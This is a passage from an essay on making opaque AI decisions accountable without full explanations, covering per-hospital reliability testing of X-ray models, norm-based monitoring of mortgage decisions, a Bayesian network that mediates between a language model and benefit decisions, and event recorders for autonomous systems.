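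Scoring each hospital's scans separately exposes this kind of shortcut, because recognising the hospital cannot raise a network's score when all the scans come from the same one. The network that scored 0.931 on the mixed scans scored only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports a more extreme drop, from 0.78 to 0.52, close to guesswork, when a network was tested on scans where fractures were equally common across different kinds of patients and hospital procedures.

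Covering the word would be a direct test, but a scan contains many other clues. Zech and colleagues divided each chest X-ray into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH scan with at least 95% certainty. Another network could tell perfectly whether a Mount Sinai portable scan came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the scans themselves.

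Durán and Jongsma's indicators allow for all these checks, but they do not identify which shortcut to look for. A hospital has to suspect that the model is relying on the scanner before it knows to sort the scans by scanner. In Zech's case that suspicion came from a heatmap, and the heatmap only had to be good enough to prompt a proper test.

Reliability testing helps most with accountability, because a hospital can show why it was reasonable to rely on a program. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already answer for how they use MRI machines they could not fully explain. Separate scores for different groups also help engineers find what needs repair. But a doctor who knows a program is right 95% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right about this patient, and its average accuracy is little help to a patient who wants to contest a diagnosis.

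### From fairness to a rule

The Glass-Box method of Aler Tubella and colleagues sets limits on each decision instead of measuring average accuracy. In the first stage, people decide what a value such as fairness means in a particular setting, write this down as norms, and turn the norms into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. In the second, they monitor whether the system meets those requirements.

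Their example is a program that decides on mortgages. Fairness could mean at least three things here: fairness between the bank and the customer, equal treatment of similar customers, or a policy that doesn't change suddenly. For the first, one possible norm is that the bank should grant a mortgage the customer can afford, meaning one whose monthly payments are below 30% of expected income. The requirement on the output is then:

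if payments / income < 0.30, the decision must be "approve"

A customer who earns $4,000 a month and would pay $1,100 of it would spend 27.5% of their income, so refusing them breaks the rule, however the model reached its decision. If the payments were $1,400, or 35%, the bank could decide either way. The rule only forbids some refusals, so the model can still approve a rich customer who would have plenty left after paying, even if the payments take a large share of their income.

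Other values lead to requirements on inputs. To protect privacy, the bank might accept only the information that customers already give the tax agency. A couple expecting a baby would not have to reveal that they plan to work part-time, even if this would cut their income by 25%. Payments that had taken 28% of their income would then take about 37%. Aler Tubella and colleagues do not claim that this is the best compromise between privacy and the bank's risk, but writing it down lets people argue about it.

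The affordability rule is easy to monitor because it can be checked one application at a time. Equal treatment is much harder to monitor because it requires comparing applications with each other. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that customers in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100 of each other, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. For 10,000 applications, that means comparing about 50 million pairs, although sorting the customers first would reduce the work.

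The bank faces a more basic problem if it adopts both norms. Suppose several customers of the same age want mortgages with payments of $1,200. One earns $4,010, so the payments are 29.9% of income and the bank must approve. Another earns $3,950, so the payments are 30.4% of income, but the bank must approve this mortgage too because the two incomes are only $60 apart. A third earns $3,860, which is within $100 of the second, so the bank must approve that mortgage as well. With enough such customers, the bank would have to lend to people who clearly could not afford it. Different figures would not help, because any cut-off separates some people who are nearly alike.

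Norms can also fail when circumstances change. A rule that caps mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate allows 6% interest when that rate is 4%, but none when it is zero. A cap of two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this problem, but Aler Tubella and colleagues note that it may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

The monitor checks only what the norms mention. A bank could refuse every black customer whose payments were above 30% of income without breaking the affordability rule. To detect this, someone would have to write a norm about race and compare many decisions. Similarly, a monitor that checked whether each scan was sharp and each output was a valid probability would not detect the X-ray shortcut.

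Where a norm does apply, it helps people catch errors and contest them. If the bank has published the rule, the customer at 27.5% can show with a calculator that the refusal was wrong. The method also helps with accountability, since the people who choose the norms must write them down. Engineers learn that the system broke a rule but not why. Aler Tubella and colleagues sketch the method but don't implement it, so it is not known how many useful norms could be turned into checks that still capture them.

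### A readable model between the language model and the decision

With monitoring, the black box still determines the decision. Leonelli would have a Bayesian network determine it instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones depend on which and a table of probabilities for each. Experts and officials would draw it up in advance. A language model would read the documents and suggest a value for each variable, the network would calculate the result, and a language model would put that result into words.

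Leonelli's example is a claim for a state benefit that depends on four conditions. The language model reads the file and finds that the claimant is unemployed, but it also finds unclear signs of regular income. These don't fit together well, so the network asks it to look again, this time only at evidence about income, such as bank statements and freelance contracts. The second reading indicates that there is no income, and the network produces this record:

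| Condition | What the language model found | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | yes, with high confidence | 0.91 |
| No income | unclear at first, then confirmed | 0.83 |
| Resident | yes | 0.97 |
| Enough contributions | 18 months | 0.88 |
| **Eligible** | – | **0.87** |

A readable record lets a claimant who has paid contributions for 24 months see the mistake and send proof. It also lets an auditor question the reasoning. In this illustration, if the law required all four conditions, the probability of being eligible could not be higher than that of the least certain condition, which is 0.83. The result of 0.87 must therefore come from some less strict rule, and the official responsible for the network should be able to say which.

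The network should treat the language model's reports as uncertain evidence. Leonelli wants each finding to shift a probability instead of fixing it. Suppose the model is ten times as likely to report "unemployed" when a claimant is unemployed as when the claimant is not. If the probability of unemployment was 50% before the report, it rises to 91%. If other evidence had put it at 10%, it rises to only 53%, so one misreading does less damage.

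Nobody knows how to get that figure of ten from a language model. Its probabilities are for the next piece of text, not for facts about a claimant, and Leonelli considers this the central mathematical problem. Four others remain:

- **Meaning.** People describe unemployment in many ways, some of them indirect, and the language model may consistently miss the passages that matter.
- Past decisions are an unsafe guide for building the network, because officials may have applied the law wrongly.
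- Institutions need procedures for settling disagreements between experts, changing the network when the law changes, and hearing challenges to it.
- A network for benefits cannot simply be reused for medical triage, so each field may need its own.

It is also unclear when the network should stop sending the language model back to the file. Leonelli does not claim to have built the system, and warns that a badly designed network would produce orderly records of wrong reasoning, which officials might trust more than an unexplained answer from a chatbot.

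The design would help most with contestability. It would also help officials catch errors and would identify who is responsible for the rules. It would be less help to an engineer trying to learn why the language model misread a letter, since the model remains a black box. For a benefit with four clear conditions, an office might do better to ask claimants four questions and check the answers. The language model is worth using only if the evidence has to be found in long documents.

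### Event recorders

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed making robots and other autonomous systems less opaque by fitting them with an "ethical black box", named after an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the system's internal state, so that investigators could work out how an accident happened and who was responsible.

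The same idea applies to programs that make or advise on decisions. For a loan, a useful record would contain the applicant's data, the model version, its output, and what the loan officer did with it. Suppose the applicant discovers a year later that the past default on their file was somebody else's, and the bank has since retrained its model. If the bank kept the record, an investigator can run the old model again without the default and see the score rise from 25 to 50, which was enough for a loan. Otherwise, it may be impossible to establish how the mistake affected the decision.

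Records of many decisions can reveal patterns that no single explanation could. If loan officers accepted the model's advice in all of 5,000 cases, the bank will struggle to argue that they used their own judgement. If a hospital records the type of scanner with every diagnosis, investigators can check whether mistakes are concentrated among patients scanned on one type. But the designers have to decide in advance what to store, and the NIH X-ray data lacked the detail that Zech needed.

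Investigators still have to interpret the evidence a recorder preserves. Even a complete log of a chatbot's messages omits any reasoning the model did not write out. Storing the model's activations as well would let investigators apply tools for examining its internals. Detailed records also contain private information, which the organisation must protect.

Recorders mainly help with accountability and repair, and they can give a person the evidence to contest a decision. They don't help a doctor notice a wrong diagnosis when it is made. Their usefulness also depends on who controls them. Flight recorders are useful largely because independent investigators can read them after a crash, whereas a company that keeps its own logs may be able to delete or withhold them. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for uses such as credit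 scoring. But an applicant who is refused credit will still need a regulator or a court with the power to demand the logs.
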